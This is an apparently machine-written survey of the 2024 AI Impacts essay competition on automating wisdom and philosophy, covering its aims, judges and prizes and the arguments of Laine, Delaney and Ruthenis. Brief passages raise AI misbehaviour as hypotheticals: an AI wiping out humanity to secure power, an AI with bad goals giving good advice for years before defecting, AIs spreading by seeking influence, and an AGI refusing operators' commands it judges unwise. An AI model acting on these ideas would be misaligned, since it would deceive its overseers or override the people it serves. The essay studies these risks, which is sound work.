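# The AI Impacts essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy

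## What the competition asked and how it was judged

The Essay Competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy was about whether and how artificial intelligence (AI) could do the kinds of thinking that people call wise or philosophical. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt ran it in 2024 with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI and its consequences. Fourteen of the 90 entries shared $25,000 in prizes. Most entrants were thinking of large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

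### The organisers' reasoning

Cotton-Barratt (2024) justified the contest in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* by arguing that AI will probably automate more and more categories of thinking. The course the world takes depends on people's choices, and people choose better when they understand the issues and have good advice. Advanced AI will put them in new situations, some with very high stakes, where past experience is less of a guide. For a while, their understanding of those situations will depend on how much good human thinking goes into them, but at some point it will probably depend on how advanced, reliable and widespread the automation of such thinking is.

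The argument so far supports better AI advice in general. The organisers singled out wisdom because a system's capacity for wisdom or philosophy might not keep up with its cleverness at a given level of general ability. They feared that the ability to automate clever action might develop faster than the ability to automate wise action. They therefore proposed the area as a target for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

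The organisers considered an obvious objection, that this is just work on AI capabilities and so makes AI more powerful in general. Their reply began with "Maybe!" They granted that wisdom is a capability, and that doing it well probably requires general abilities well beyond those of 2024's systems. Their answer was the same worry, that wisdom could fall behind other capabilities. This defence works only if wisdom can lag and research can speed it up without speeding up the rest just as much. The announcement did not argue for either claim at length, and it invited entrants to do so. Thane Ruthenis, who won $6,000, gave some reason to doubt that wisdom would lag, arguing in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that human-level and superhuman AIs would be wise and philosophical.

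The organisers used "wisdom" to mean "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". Their example of unwise planning was a series of clever steps, each following well from the one before, in which the planner forgets what the plan was for and the last steps conflict with the original goal. They also thought wisdom involved noticing when an old ontology (the set of basic concepts people use to divide a subject into parts they can study) contains a bad assumption. These may be different skills, since a planner could remember the goal and still be thinking in the wrong concepts.

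The organizers used "philosophy" to mean trying to find answers by thinking things through when one cannot observe the answers, which they took to be close to the academic sense. They called philosophical thinking an important part of the wider subject, but were unsure whether automating wisdom and automating philosophy were one topic, two, or more.

The definition of wisdom specifies what good thinking avoids but not how it works, so it covers both slow calculation and quick intuition. One winner, Oscar Delaney, complained in *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* that this is hardly different from plain rationality. The definition of philosophy makes progress hard to measure, because there is no answer key for a question whose answer nobody can observe. The organisers suggested a "science of philosophy" that would test AI models on questions new to them while withholding the true answers.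 Such a test needs philosophical questions that people have already settled, and it is unclear how many of those exist.

Cotton-Barratt listed four kinds of error that progress might help to prevent:

- Unwise human actions. People predictably do things that they later regret, and advice from a wise AI that they had reason to trust could make this rarer.
- Human philosophical errors. Some decisions rest on a philosophical view, for instance about whether AI systems are conscious or should have rights, and people may have to decide before they have thought the matter through.
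- Unwise AI actions. In the extreme case an AI wipes out humanity to secure its own power and, on later reflection, wishes it had not.
- AI philosophical errors. Superintelligent systems that in effect run the world might take a wrong stance on something like acausal trade, a supposed form of bargaining between agents who cannot communicate and who act on their predictions of one another. Trading would be a large mistake if the idea makes no sense, and refusing to trade would be one if it does.

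To avoid their own errors, people need good advice that they can recognize as good. Avoiding errors by AIs requires either wiser AIs or an agreement among people about which kinds of thinking to keep for themselves, a possibility the announcement allowed for. The extinction example assumes that the AI has values that, on reflection, condemn what it did. An AI without such values would have nothing to regret, and greater wisdom might only make its plan more likely to succeed.

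The organisers declined to say which error worried them most, because they thought the area was too little explored for confident guesses. They saw its breadth as an advantage, since the same work might help against several threats, including unforeseen ones. They presented these opinions as approximately their own, not as the position of AI Impacts.

### Questions, rules and judges

The announcement sorted its suggested questions into four categories. "Automation of wisdom" covered the nature of the thinking worth automating, the traps in thinking that is clever but unwise, and ways to measure either. "Automation of philosophy" covered what kinds of philosophy language models do well or badly, how fast they have improved compared with other tasks, and which kinds of training or prompting help. "Thinking ahead" concerned the research that people should do before they need the results, and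 the core of the problem that humans would have to handle themselves. "Ecosystems" dealt with which institutions should host such research, what incentives might distort it, and what proofs, audits or track records would give voters and officials good reason to trust an AI's advice.

Entrants could submit almost any form of writing not published before 2024, such as a fictional business plan, though the organisers mainly expected essays of 500 to 5,000 words. The organisers also welcomed the use of AI, provided that entrants disclosed it. They later judged that only one of the 90 entries was obviously written by a language model alone.

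The judges had four criteria. An entry should tackle an important aspect of the subject, contain good analysis or valuable new ideas, be clear, succinct and suitably careful in its claims, and offer something the judges would be excited to see others build on. An entry could do well without being strong in both analysis and ideas. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, thought the essay with the largest prize lacked a big original idea but deserved a top prize for its scholarship and its many smaller ideas, and thought the runner-up was rich in ideas but weak in analysis. Entries could also win prizes without sharing the organisers' aims. Delaney's essay, which argued against making early AIs wise at all, won $500.

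Cotton-Barratt announced the competition on 16 April 2024 and set a deadline of 14 July. The plan was to contact winners within four weeks of that date, but the judges were still deliberating in mid-September. Cotton-Barratt had written to the winners by 22 September, ten weeks after the deadline. AI Impacts published the results on 28 October in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which included both praise and criticism of the winning essays.

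Four people judged the shortlist:

- Andreas Stuhlmüller is chief executive and co-founder of Elicit, a company that builds AI for high-quality reasoning, starting with science. He had earlier founded Ought, a non-profit, to work on how AI could advance wisdom in particular.
- Linh Chi Nguyen works on the decision theories of AI systems, that is, the principles by which they choose between actions.
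- Bradford Saad, a philosopher of mind at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, studies among other things the risk that future AI agents cause catastrophes through philosophical mistakes.
- David Manley is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan who has worked on semantics, ontology and epistemology.

The announcement had named a fifth judge, Wei Dai, who withdrew from the formal judging because of what AI Impacts called "timing issues". In the published comments, Nguyen discussed all fourteen winners, Saad discussed seven and Manley three, while Stuhlmüller gave only an overall view. Six of the $500 essays received individual comments only from Nguyen.

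### The prizes and the winners

The announced prizes were $10,000 for first place, $5,000 for second, $2,000 for the best remaining entry in each of the four categories, and $500 for each of four runners-up. The organisers paid out the same total but divided it differently, giving $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000 to the top four entries and $500 each to ten others. AI Impacts explained that the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, so the organisers divided $20,000 among those four according to the judges' average views. They gave more $500 prizes than planned because a good number of other entries seemed to deserve something.

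The organisers dropped all the category prizes because many entries belonged to several categories and people disagreed about which. They still kept the implied promise that the best entry in each category would get at least $2,000, because the top four entries together covered every category. Only four entries won $2,000 or more, whereas six would have under the old schedule. The change also means that the order of the top four carries little weight, especially the $1,000 difference between first and second.

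| Author | Essay | Prize | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Laine | *Wisdom, amortised optimisation, and AI* (three parts) | $7,000 | Much wisdom is amortised optimisation: applying results distilled from past data and problem-solving, as opposed to searching through the options afresh. |
| Thane Ruthenis | *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* | $6,000 | Philosophy derives new ontologies; wisdom consists of rules of thumb for judging other rules of thumb. |
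| Chris Leong | *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, with a companion essay, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* | $4,000 | There are four obvious ways to make AI wise, each with costs, and a self-reinforcing growth of wisdom is plausible. |
| Gabriel Recchia | *Should we just be building more datasets?* | $3,000 | Datasets for skills such as detecting errors and misleading statements would help people to oversee AI and avoid large mistakes. |
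| Jordan Arel | *Designing Artificial Wisdom: The Wise Workflow Research Organization* | $500 | A research organisation could build AI workflows into its own work and automate a growing share of it. |
| Richard Yetter Chappell | *Philosophy's Digital Future* | $500 | AI could map the philosophical literature and show which objections nobody has answered. |
| Jimmy Alfonso Licon | *Synthetic Socrates and the Philosophers of the Future* | $500 | Philosophers who care about finding deep truths have reason to help create artificial philosophers. |
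| Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg | *The Web of Belief* | $500 | AI can help non-experts to build Bayesian networks, which chart how strongly beliefs support one another. |
| Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley | *Wise AI support for government decision-making* | $500 | Governments need AI advisers that answer the questions officials should have asked. |
| Jacob Sparks | *Machines and moral judgement* | $500 | An AI that is both general and good must make moral judgements, and current systems lack true moral reasoning. |
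| Maximilian Noichl | *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: to orient ourselves in thinking* | $500 | Language models can already help to organise philosophy, even if they cannot yet write interesting philosophy. |
| Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel | *Cross-context deduction* | $500 | To do philosophy well, language models must draw conclusions from premises that lie in separate contexts. |
| Maria Avramidou | *Evolutionary perspectives on AI values* | $500 | Evolution does not show that AIs must become selfish. |
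| Oscar Delaney | *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* | $500 | Wisdom is intuitive and hard to check, so early AGIs (AIs with the full range of human cognitive abilities) should reason carefully and openly instead. |

Avramidou's essay is somewhat different from the others. It responds to the argument that competition between AI systems will select for selfish ones, and uses examples from evolution to argue that this outcome is not inevitable. Nguyen found the essay somewhat off-topic and was not persuaded that its evolutionary examples have any bearing on AI.

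After choosing the winners, the judges sent them feedback and let them revise their essays. Most of the published comments are about the versions the judges first read, so they may criticise faults that have since been fixed. Some of the revisions were large. Laine divided one long essay into three and, according to Manley, had originally made a bolder claim about how optimisation relates to wisdom. Leong split one submission into two and softened its central recommendation, which was to train AI to imitate wise people. Recchia added more detail on what the datasets should contain, which Nguyen had found lacking.

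### The judges' overall verdicts

More than half of the prize money went to Laine and Ruthenis, whose essays are mostly conceptual, but the judges were less keen on that kind of work than you would expect from that share. Nguyen's reservation about both essays was that such foundational work takes a long time to have any effect. Saad, commenting on Recchia's essay, wanted to encourage sensible and fairly simple proposals over attempts at theoretical insight.

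Saad also recorded how the entries had changed his views. He had expected big theoretical insights about automating philosophy to be extremely hard to come by, and the entries made him more confident of this. He had been mildly optimistic about narrower theory and practical work, and he became more so. His views on automating wisdom changed more. He had doubted that it was a fruitful line of research, but came away thinking that there was more theoretical work to do than he had supposed and that the subject deserved more than the very little effort it was getting. He suggested leaving foundational work to senior philosophers, such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson, working with AI researchers. He recommended narrower or more applied problems to newcomers and non-philosophers.

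Stuhlmüller's reaction was blunter: "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". He wanted work on the subject to improve the concepts, contain sound reasoning, and connect to experiments, observations or working systems. He estimated that the essays averaged between 1 and 1.5 of these three qualities. Different essays had different ones, so he saw no built-in limit on how many an essay could have, and he suggested that anyone could develop a winning essay where it was weakest. He also noticed that none of the entries seemed to directly answer some of the best questions in the announcement, especially those under "Thinking ahead" and "Ecosystems". Both categories concern whether the problem will solve itself without special effort, and the organisers' case for treating wisdom separately from other AI capabilities depends on the answer.

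## Wisdom as distilled experience, and whether AI should have it

Whether wisdom will lag behind an AI's other abilities depends partly on what wisdom is. Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, argued that much of it is distilled experience, which language models have plenty of. Oscar Delaney, one of the $500 winners, argued that it is intuition. On both accounts, a wise judgement can be hard to explain. Laine considered this normal for knowledge people gain by trial and error, and asked how AI would change that process, while Delaney thought it was a reason not to make early AGIs wise at all.

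### Searching and remembering

Laine began with the contrasts people draw between intelligence and wisdom. They see intelligence as fast, young and good at new ideas, with reasoning that can be shown, and wisdom as slow, old, drawn from elders and culture, right about large things and hard to check. He thought most of these contrasts follow from AI researcher Beren Millidge's distinction between two ways of solving problems. Direct optimisation searches through the options when a problem arises, while amortised optimisation applies results distilled earlier. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a summary of Millidge's original post, describes amortised optimisation as learning from a dataset of earlier problems and their successful solutions.

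Chess shows the difference. Let x be the position on the board and y a possible move. A direct optimiser computes

f(x) = argmax R(x, y), over all y in A,

where A is the set of available moves, R estimates how good each would be, and "argmax" picks the move with the highest estimate. A program might get its estimates by working through the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. Extra computing power during the game helps, because the program can look at more moves or judge each one better.

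An amortised optimiser computes

f(x) = g(x; φ̂), where φ̂ = argmin E[L(y, g(x; φ))], over all φ in Φ.

Here g is something like a neural network and φ is its adjustable settings, which range over the set Φ. The dataset pairs positions with good moves, and L measures how far the network's move is from the one in the data. Training finds the settings φ̂ that minimize the average error E[L]. Nearly all the work happens before the game, and the trained network can produce a move without comparing alternatives. Laine noted that a record of how each move has done in each position would also count. The player would still choose the move with the highest score, but the scores would come from past results.

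Real cases mix the two. A programmer who invents a sorting method from scratch still uses a language that other people designed, and evolution, which does no thinking, produced humans who can search. So Laine classified things by their history. He used "optimised artefact" to mean anything, such as a tool, plan or idea, that is too well suited to some use to have arisen by chance. A wise person, on his definition, is good at using existing optimised artefacts to make new ones. Laine pointed out that "wise" in this sense, like "intelligent", does not imply "morally good".

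His clearest example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution. The Fuegians of South America make arrows in a 14-step process that uses seven tools and six materials. Every step improves the arrow, but no single person invented the process or could have. Each generation learns it from its elders.

Laine considered whether language models are extreme cases of wisdom without much intelligence, as this account suggests. He roughly estimated that GPT-4 could have produced 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the computation used to train it. A person could speak only about 300,000 words in the working time that a 16-year education takes. Laine thought that models already served many programmers as a wise senior colleague, but that their wisdom was shallower than a person's and that they were bad at judging what to believe. If that is right, a large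 store of distilled data is not enough for wisdom. David Manley, one of the judges, argued similarly that GPT-1 consists of amortised optimisation, yet nobody would call it wise.

### How quickly experience goes out of date

Distilled experience is most valuable when there is a lot of it and the world changes slowly. Laine's second essay observed that industrialisation had already made experience less valuable, so that parents now ask their children for advice about technology. He built a simple model to see whether AI-driven growth would make accumulated experience irrelevant.

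Let d(t) be the effort the world puts into direct problem-solving at time t, and a(t) the results of past effort that are still relevant. If w is the share of results that remain relevant after a given time, then

a(t) = ∫ d(s) w(t − s) ds, over all past times s up to t.

As the ratio r = a/d rises, looking up what others have found becomes a better choice relative to working things out afresh. Laine warned that only changes in r are meaningful, because the units are arbitrary.

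Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate g and relevance fades at a steady rate k. Then d(s) = e^(gs) and w(t − s) = e^(−k(t−s)), the integral comes to e^(gt)/(g + k), and r = 1/(g + k). With growth of 2% a year and decay of 3%, r is 20, so the usable stock equals twenty years of work at the current pace. If AI raised growth to 30%, r would fall to about 6 after five years and eventually to about 3. The 30% is an illustration, but Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined the case for AI speeding up economic growth roughly tenfold. Economic output is only a loose stand-in for problem-solving effort, though.

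Laine tried three patterns of growth and three of decay. Working out the integrals gives these long-run values of r:

| Growth of effort | Results never go out of date | Results last T years | Relevance fades at rate k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | t (keeps rising) | T | 1/k |
| Polynomial (as tⁿ) | t/(n + 1) (keeps rising) | T | 1/k |
| Exponential (at rate g) | 1/g | (1 − e^(−gT))/g | 1/(g + k) |

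One entry differs from Laine's text. He writes that r keeps growing when effort grows polynomially and relevance fades exponentially, which seems to be a mistake. For large t the integral is close to tⁿ/k, and dividing by tⁿ leaves the constant 1/k. His own explanation, that anything old enough has almost no weight, also suggests that r approaches a constant. With the correction, r keeps growing forever only if old results never go out of date and effort grows more slowly than exponentially.

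Laine concluded that even radical growth would probably leave civilisation relying on its accumulated wisdom, because r does not fall towards zero in any of the nine cases. This result depends on the growth patterns he tried. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In Laine's model, g would then keep rising and r would shrink towards zero. He said the model is less useful just after a very fast take-off in AI capabilities, which is when the organisers most wanted good judgement.

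The situation is different for a single person, who controls a tiny share of the world's effort but can consult most of its results. The stock of existing results matters more and more to that person as long as new results arrive faster than old ones become outdated. Laine gave this as one reason why education has become so important. He expected AI to help large organisations in particular. A hundred people in an office do not add up to one mind a hundred times as powerful, but a company with enough chips might be able to overtake the start-ups that now out-think it.

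Millidge returned to the subject in July 2026 with Laine's essays in mind, and predicted that amortised optimisation would increasingly dominate. He pictured the problems a civilisation has solved as a sphere. Direct optimisation pushes the surface outwards, while anyone can look up the solutions inside, and the volume grows faster than the surface. This is the polynomial case without decay. If the radius grows steadily, effort rises as t² and r as t/3.

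Millidge did allow for decay, comparing stored knowledge to capital that needs upkeep, as old websites do. He argued that better technology makes the upkeep easier. That lowers k in the formula, but even with k at zero, r cannot exceed 1/g, which is 50 at 2% growth and only 3.3 at 30%. So his prediction fits Laine's model only if growth eventually slows. He may still be right, because the model omits the effort of finding an old answer and adapting it to a new problem, which language models have greatly reduced. Millidge called his argument speculative, and it assumes a world of many AIs that share knowledge very quickly, with no single AI in charge.

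### Large plans, and culture among AIs

The organisers cared about large-scale errors, so Laine needed to show that avoiding them takes distilled experience. He starts by arguing that no planner can examine every option. Ten steps with 20 options each allow about ten trillion possible plans. One remedy is to use rules of thumb, learned from experience, to discard most options early. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did this when it searched through possible continuations, using neural networks trained on many games to choose which moves to examine and to judge how good a position was.

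Small differences in such judgement compound over several steps. In an earlier post, *A model of research skill*, Laine imagined a proof that takes four steps. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step completes the proof on 41% of attempts, while someone who is right 60% of the time completes it on 13%. He thought this was why an experienced supervisor could find a way forward in fifteen minutes that a student had missed for hours.

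The other remedy is to plan in bigger units, as governments do when they think about allies and fronts and leave individual divisions to others. The planner then has to know how the big units behave, and can learn this from history if there is enough of it. Otherwise the planner has to model them from smaller parts, such as economics and the behaviour of individual people. Laine thought that knowledge of these parts also came mostly from experience.

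I find the argument for rules of thumb convincing, but it shows only that good planning requires experience and leaves open how much else is needed.

Laine accepted that the difficulty is greatest with AI itself, which has few historical parallels. He suggested that AI could help by making war games and other simulations cheap enough to run often, though he doubted that near-future AIs could take over strategic planning completely.

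His third essay considered how AI would affect the supply of experience. Humans learn a lot by copying successful people, often without knowing which habits caused the success. In Fiji, for example, taboos stop pregnant women from eating sharks, whose flesh contains chemicals that raise the risk of birth defects, though the people who kept the taboos did not know about the chemicals. Blind copying works only if the role model has roughly the same goals and abilities as the copier. AIs may differ from humans in both, so Laine thought they would make poor role models. They might also weaken copying among humans, because if AI does most of the science, fewer young people will pick up the habits of great scientists.

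Cultural evolution might work far better among AIs than it does among people. A human apprentice can need months to learn a skill, but anyone with access to an AI that has learned it can copy that AI at once, and the best system at a task could soon be doing most of that task worldwide. Selection among many copies could then produce abilities that no developer planned and no AI worked out. Laine therefore wanted developers to prevent AIs from multiplying by being persuasive or seeking influence, and to study what leads one AI to imitate another. He extrapolated these predictions from human history and had no experiments to support them.

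### Delaney's argument

In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Delaney replaced the organisers' definition of wisdom with his own, "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". Someone who produces a flowchart with twenty premises and a probability for each may be thinking very well, but Delaney would call that person smart rather than wise. He too used AlphaGo as an analogy, comparing wisdom to the network that immediately identifies strong-looking moves and careful reasoning to the search that works through what would follow.

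People can report their intuitions more easily than they can justify them. A person can say that somebody seems suspicious without knowing what gave that impression, and the reasons they think of afterwards are often not the real ones. Similarly, AlphaGo's network can output good moves but not the reasons for them. Delaney guessed that connecting it to a language model would mostly produce explanations made up after the fact.

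He then imagined a period in which AIs have better intuitions than humans, but not so much better that people would want to trust them blindly. Even a vastly superhuman AI might have the wrong goals. He argued that during this period humans must be able to check the justification for anything an AI proposes to do, and that wise intuitions do not come with justifications.

So Delaney preferred a "Peter Singer AI" to a "Dalai Lama AI". The first, named after the moral philosopher, would openly work out what follows from moral intuitions that most people share. The second would offer deep insights that nobody could verify. Humans would still supply the intuitions. Once people had very good grounds for trusting AIs, they might hand important decisions to one that did not have to explain itself, but he did not want this as an early goal.

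The AlphaGo comparison causes trouble for this plan. Delaney himself noted that AlphaGo's search would be hopeless without the network, because there are too many possible games. A Peter Singer AI would likewise face too many possible arguments, so it would need intuition about which ones to pursue. People could instead insist that nobody acts on its intuitions until someone has checked where they lead. This demand is more modest and often easier to meet, since a proof is just as good if its author began with a hunch. It helps less with moral and strategic questions, where there may be no proof to check.

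Delaney also wanted developers to train AIs to always report truthfully, in ordinary language, what is going on inside them. One reader of his essay applied this to language models, saying it is better to improve their written reasoning, and keep it faithful, than to improve what they can do without writing anything down. But frontier models have since come to solve hard problems increasingly without visible reasoning, which makes Delaney's worry more pressing and his remedy harder to carry out.

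Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, liked how Delaney questioned the competition's premise but thought the essay stopped too early. She said that in a fuller version he would have asked what the organisers found attractive about wisdom, and whether some related property was worth promoting in AI. He might also have weighed his concern against the benefits of wise AI.

The organisers' definition answers her first question fairly directly. They wanted thinking that avoids large-scale errors, and such thinking need not be intuitive or hard to explain. Cotton-Barratt did not insist on a precise meaning for the word, and wrote of helping people to take wise actions "(whatever that means)". A Peter Singer AI that kept people out of disasters would be wise in the organisers' sense, so Delaney's title overstates his disagreement with them. His objection does apply if Laine is right that avoiding large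 errors depends heavily on distilled experience, because some of the most useful advice may then come without reasons.

### Whether a good record is reason enough

Manley advised anyone who read Laine's essays to read Delaney's as well. Manley himself objected that amortised optimisation does not separate wise judgements from unwise ones, because following inherited practice draws on distilled experience whether doing so is wise or foolish. At best, an arrow-maker knows that many generations have refined the method and that a fresh design would probably be worse. At worst, people copy a custom out of superstition and keep copying it after it has begun to do harm. Manley thought the difference lay in open, deliberate reasoning about when to rely on tradition, and that the wisest course is often to reject it. He added that selection need not favour anything useful, since some ideas spread only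 because they are good at spreading.

Manley was commenting on Laine's bolder original submission, and the published version partly accepts his points. Laine wrote that inherited results help only while they remain relevant, and only if the people or processes that produced them were aiming at, or selecting for, something useful to the user. He also agreed that applying them well normally takes good judgement about evidence.

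But Laine did not accept that a wise person must be able to say why a practice works. His example was manioc, a root that slowly poisons people who do not prepare it properly. A sceptical villager might decide that the traditional method wastes time, find that simple boiling seems to work just as well, and fall ill twenty years later without ever making the connection. The neighbours who kept to the old method could say only that their people had always done it that way. Laine thought this could be a good reason. If the villagers who follow tradition most closely also do best, and nobody can remember anyone benefiting from defying it, then ordinary induction favours the tradition. He thought it was too demanding to require that they also understand why induction works.

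Manley and Laine are closer here than they first appear. A villager who reasons that tradition has usually been right is giving an open reason for relying on it, and Manley's arrow-maker does much the same. Manley and Laine would disagree about a villager who copies without any such reasoning. Laine acknowledged that in another of Henrich's cases, people asked to explain a tradition made up nonsensical reasons. It seems better to say that their culture had stored something valuable than to call them wise, since they would have copied a harmful custom just as readily.

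This suggests that a long public record of good results could justify some trust in an AI adviser that cannot explain itself. People already rely on experienced colleagues in this way. Millidge observed that when work is hard to specify or check, as research is, employers tend to give it to people they know well and whose motives they share. A track record and shared motives are both hard to establish for an AI. The decisions that worried the organisers are rare and new, so there may be few earlier cases to judge by, and an AI with bad goals could give good advice for years while it had little to gain from giving bad advice.

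## Whether AI can do philosophy

Distilled experience helps least when a decision depends on concepts that nobody has worked out yet. Thane Ruthenis, who won the second-largest prize, thought working out such concepts was the core of philosophy. He believed the main obstacle to automating philosophy and wisdom was the lack of definitions precise enough to show whether an attempt at either had succeeded.

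### Finding concepts and using them

In the essay AI Impacts published, Ruthenis defined philosophical reasoning as deriving a new ontology for some part of reality. A good ontology is compact, covers almost everything in its domain and supports accurate predictions. The chemist's ontology of atoms, molecules and reactions is a good one. An earlier, bad one included phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning materials gave off. To explain their experiments, they had to assume that phlogiston had positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn.

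Ruthenis based his formal version on work by John Wentworth. Let L be a set of low-level variables L_1, L_2 and so on, and let H be the high-level concepts. H suits L if

P(L_i | L\L_i, H) ≈ P(L_i | H),

where L\L_i means all the variables except L_i. Once you know H, learning about the other variables tells you almost nothing more about this one.

Suppose each variable describes one object in a collection, and you don't know what the objects are. If the first five have trunks, bark and leaves, you will expect the sixth to have them too. If you had known from the start that they were all trees, and what trees are like, the first five would hardly have changed your expectations about the sixth. The remaining unknowns, such as how many leaves a tree has, are specific to each tree, so you can study each one separately.

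Ruthenis contrasted deriving H with applying an H that people already have. An engineer who turns the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers works down from H to L. An analyst who estimates how a fault in the reactor would affect global nuclear policy works up from L to H. Both jobs can be very hard, but the concepts already exist. Someone deriving H has to search through possible ways of dividing up the subject and test them on many examples. Scientists do this too, but Ruthenis thought that philosophers do it for reality as a whole. When they succeed, part of their subject becomes a separate science, as physics and psychology did.

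A complete description of every tree would also satisfy the formula, because the other trees would add no further information, but it would be useless as an ontology. Ruthenis rules this out by separately requiring the ontology to be compact.

David Manley raised a different problem in the judges' comments, which AI Impacts published with the results. A tree can be described in many incompatible ways, since it can't have both 10,000 and 12,000 leaves. If each L_i were a rival description of the same tree, the truth of one would give all the others a probability of zero, although H alone allows every one of them, and the two sides of the formula would differ. The published essay avoids this because each L_i there stands for a different tree, or for a different part of one object. But H still has to leave out exact totals, such as the number of leaves on a single tree. Otherwise the counts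 on all the branches but one would determine the last, so the branches would not be independent.

Manley's other, more serious objection was that physicists who argue about whether strings are fundamental are choosing an ontology, but are still doing physics. Philosophers of physics mostly ask how such ontologies relate to reality, especially where no experiment could decide between them even in principle. Manley therefore separated philosophy from science by the evidence available, which is close to the organisers' definition, whereas Ruthenis separated them by how general the subject is. An AI that found good ontologies for physics could test them by experiment, so its success would not show that it could handle questions with no observable answers.

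Another judge, Bradford Saad, thought that Ruthenis had captured a narrow part of philosophy at best and hadn't shown deep familiarity with the discipline. Ruthenis's account of ethics is an example. He described moral philosophy as working out the rules behind our moral feelings. To learn whether stealing feels bad because it is unfair or because you fear getting caught, you can imagine a theft that nobody would discover. You might then generalize from disliking theft and killing to not wanting to hurt people. Ruthenis granted that somebody must decide which feelings to count, such as whether to ignore violent impulses. He treated this as a choice of data, but much of moral philosophy consists of arguments about that choice, and the formula doesn't help with them.

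### Judging a way of thinking by its results

Ruthenis's definition of wisdom starts from the fact that causes X produce effects Y. A planner reasons in the opposite direction, from a desired effect to an action that would bring it about, which Ruthenis wrote as Y → X. A wise person takes that whole way of reasoning and predicts what will happen to someone who relies on it:

(Y → X) → Y.

Suppose you have an early appointment and are reading a good book at one in the morning. One more chapter will take fifteen minutes and make little difference to how tired you are, so you read it. The same argument works after each chapter, and you read about 23 of them, until it is 6:40. A week later you are in the same position. A clever but unwise person repeats the calculation, while a wise one remembers where it led and goes to sleep.

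Ruthenis's second example is a pacifist who is offered pills that each pay $1 million and make them 1% more willing to kill. The pacifist expects to remain peaceful after ten pills and plans to give the money to charity. But when they decide whether to take an eleventh, they will already be 10% more willing to kill, and may find 20% acceptable. At 20% they may accept 40%, and so on up to 100%.

Manley thought this account described one thing wise people characteristically do, and preferred it to Laine's because it explains why many products of distilled experience are not wise. Ruthenis also disagreed with Laine about how much wisdom depends on experience. He accepted that people usually store wisdom as habits and common sense, but thought anyone with a good enough model of a subject could calculate it without practical experience. He therefore expected superhuman AIs to become wise faster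 than people.

His definition requires the wise person to make a difficult judgement about which earlier cases involved the same way of reasoning. The reader in the example could compare the decision with other late nights, or with small delays in general, most of which do no harm. Ruthenis noted that people can rely on such comparisons too much, but gave no rule for choosing them. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, found many of his claims "merely stated instead of argued for", though AI Impacts says Ruthenis edited the final version to address some of the judges' criticisms.

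### Competent machines with confused operators

Ruthenis was confident that AGIs would be philosophically competent, but most of this conclusion follows from his definitions. He defined philosophical reasoning as discovering new abstractions, and an AGI as a system that can discover new abstractions in any environment that has them and use them fluently in pursuit of its goals. He also argued that dividing the world into parts that can be studied separately saves computation, so any efficient agent with limited resources would want to do it. Similarly, he argued that an AI making long-term plans would want to be wise, because wisdom makes plans work better.

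These arguments barely address timing, which was the organisers' concern. Ruthenis thought a system with no philosophical ability could write graduate-level essays and complete formulaic engineering projects, in which case AI would become clever before it could do philosophy. He expected such systems to pose no existential risk unless people misused them, but he gave little argument for this.

He was more worried about the people in charge. If the excited operators of a new AGI told it to solve world hunger, it could carry out the plan they have in mind, look for a better one, warn them that sudden action on that scale might provoke other governments, or insist that they think more clearly before giving such orders. Each would be a way of doing what the operators mean. An AGI that follows the surface meaning of commands would understand an order to make as much money as possible and carry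 it out skilfully, without asking whether a wiser person would have given it. An obedient AGI might also explain acausal blackmail (threats from agents it cannot communicate with) to an operator who then wrongly orders it to give in.

This part of the essay is persuasive even if one rejects Ruthenis's definition of philosophy. Finding a remedy is harder. He thought that an AGI might need to refuse commands it judged unwise, but then people would have to trust its philosophical judgement over their own. He also listed the option of having the AGI warn its operators and let them call off the plan. This leaves the decision with them but works only if they understand the warning. Ruthenis saw a similar circularity at the design stage, since designers must already be fairly good at philosophy to see why this matters.

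### New ideas from machines

Ruthenis thought that language models would not be good at any type of philosophical reasoning, because they could apply the vast store of abstractions they had absorbed from people but could not derive new ones. Laine agreed that the models of 2024 were bad at anything like finding a paradigm shift. He pointed out that many people were using them, yet nobody had reported a model being the main source of the concept for a breakthrough, even one the size of a decent research paper. In AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Maximilian Noichl was also doubtful. He wrote that the models could repeat classic arguments reasonably well, but that this fitted the view that they mostly reproduce and adapt existing text. He also noted that they played chess passably but were abysmal at tic-tac-toe.

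Laine's evidence is now out of date. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had released the proof on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is much more than a decent research paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only apply abstractions people have already worked out.

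The proof doesn't settle whether AIs can derive ontologies. People had posed the conjecture and defined its terms, and the AI found something new within an existing field. Ruthenis's scheme has no obvious place for this, because the main concepts were given, as they are when someone applies a known H, but finding the construction took the kind of search that he associated with philosophy. The proof makes his distinction look less sharp, but AI would have to produce something like a useful new field of study to show that it can do what he called philosophy.

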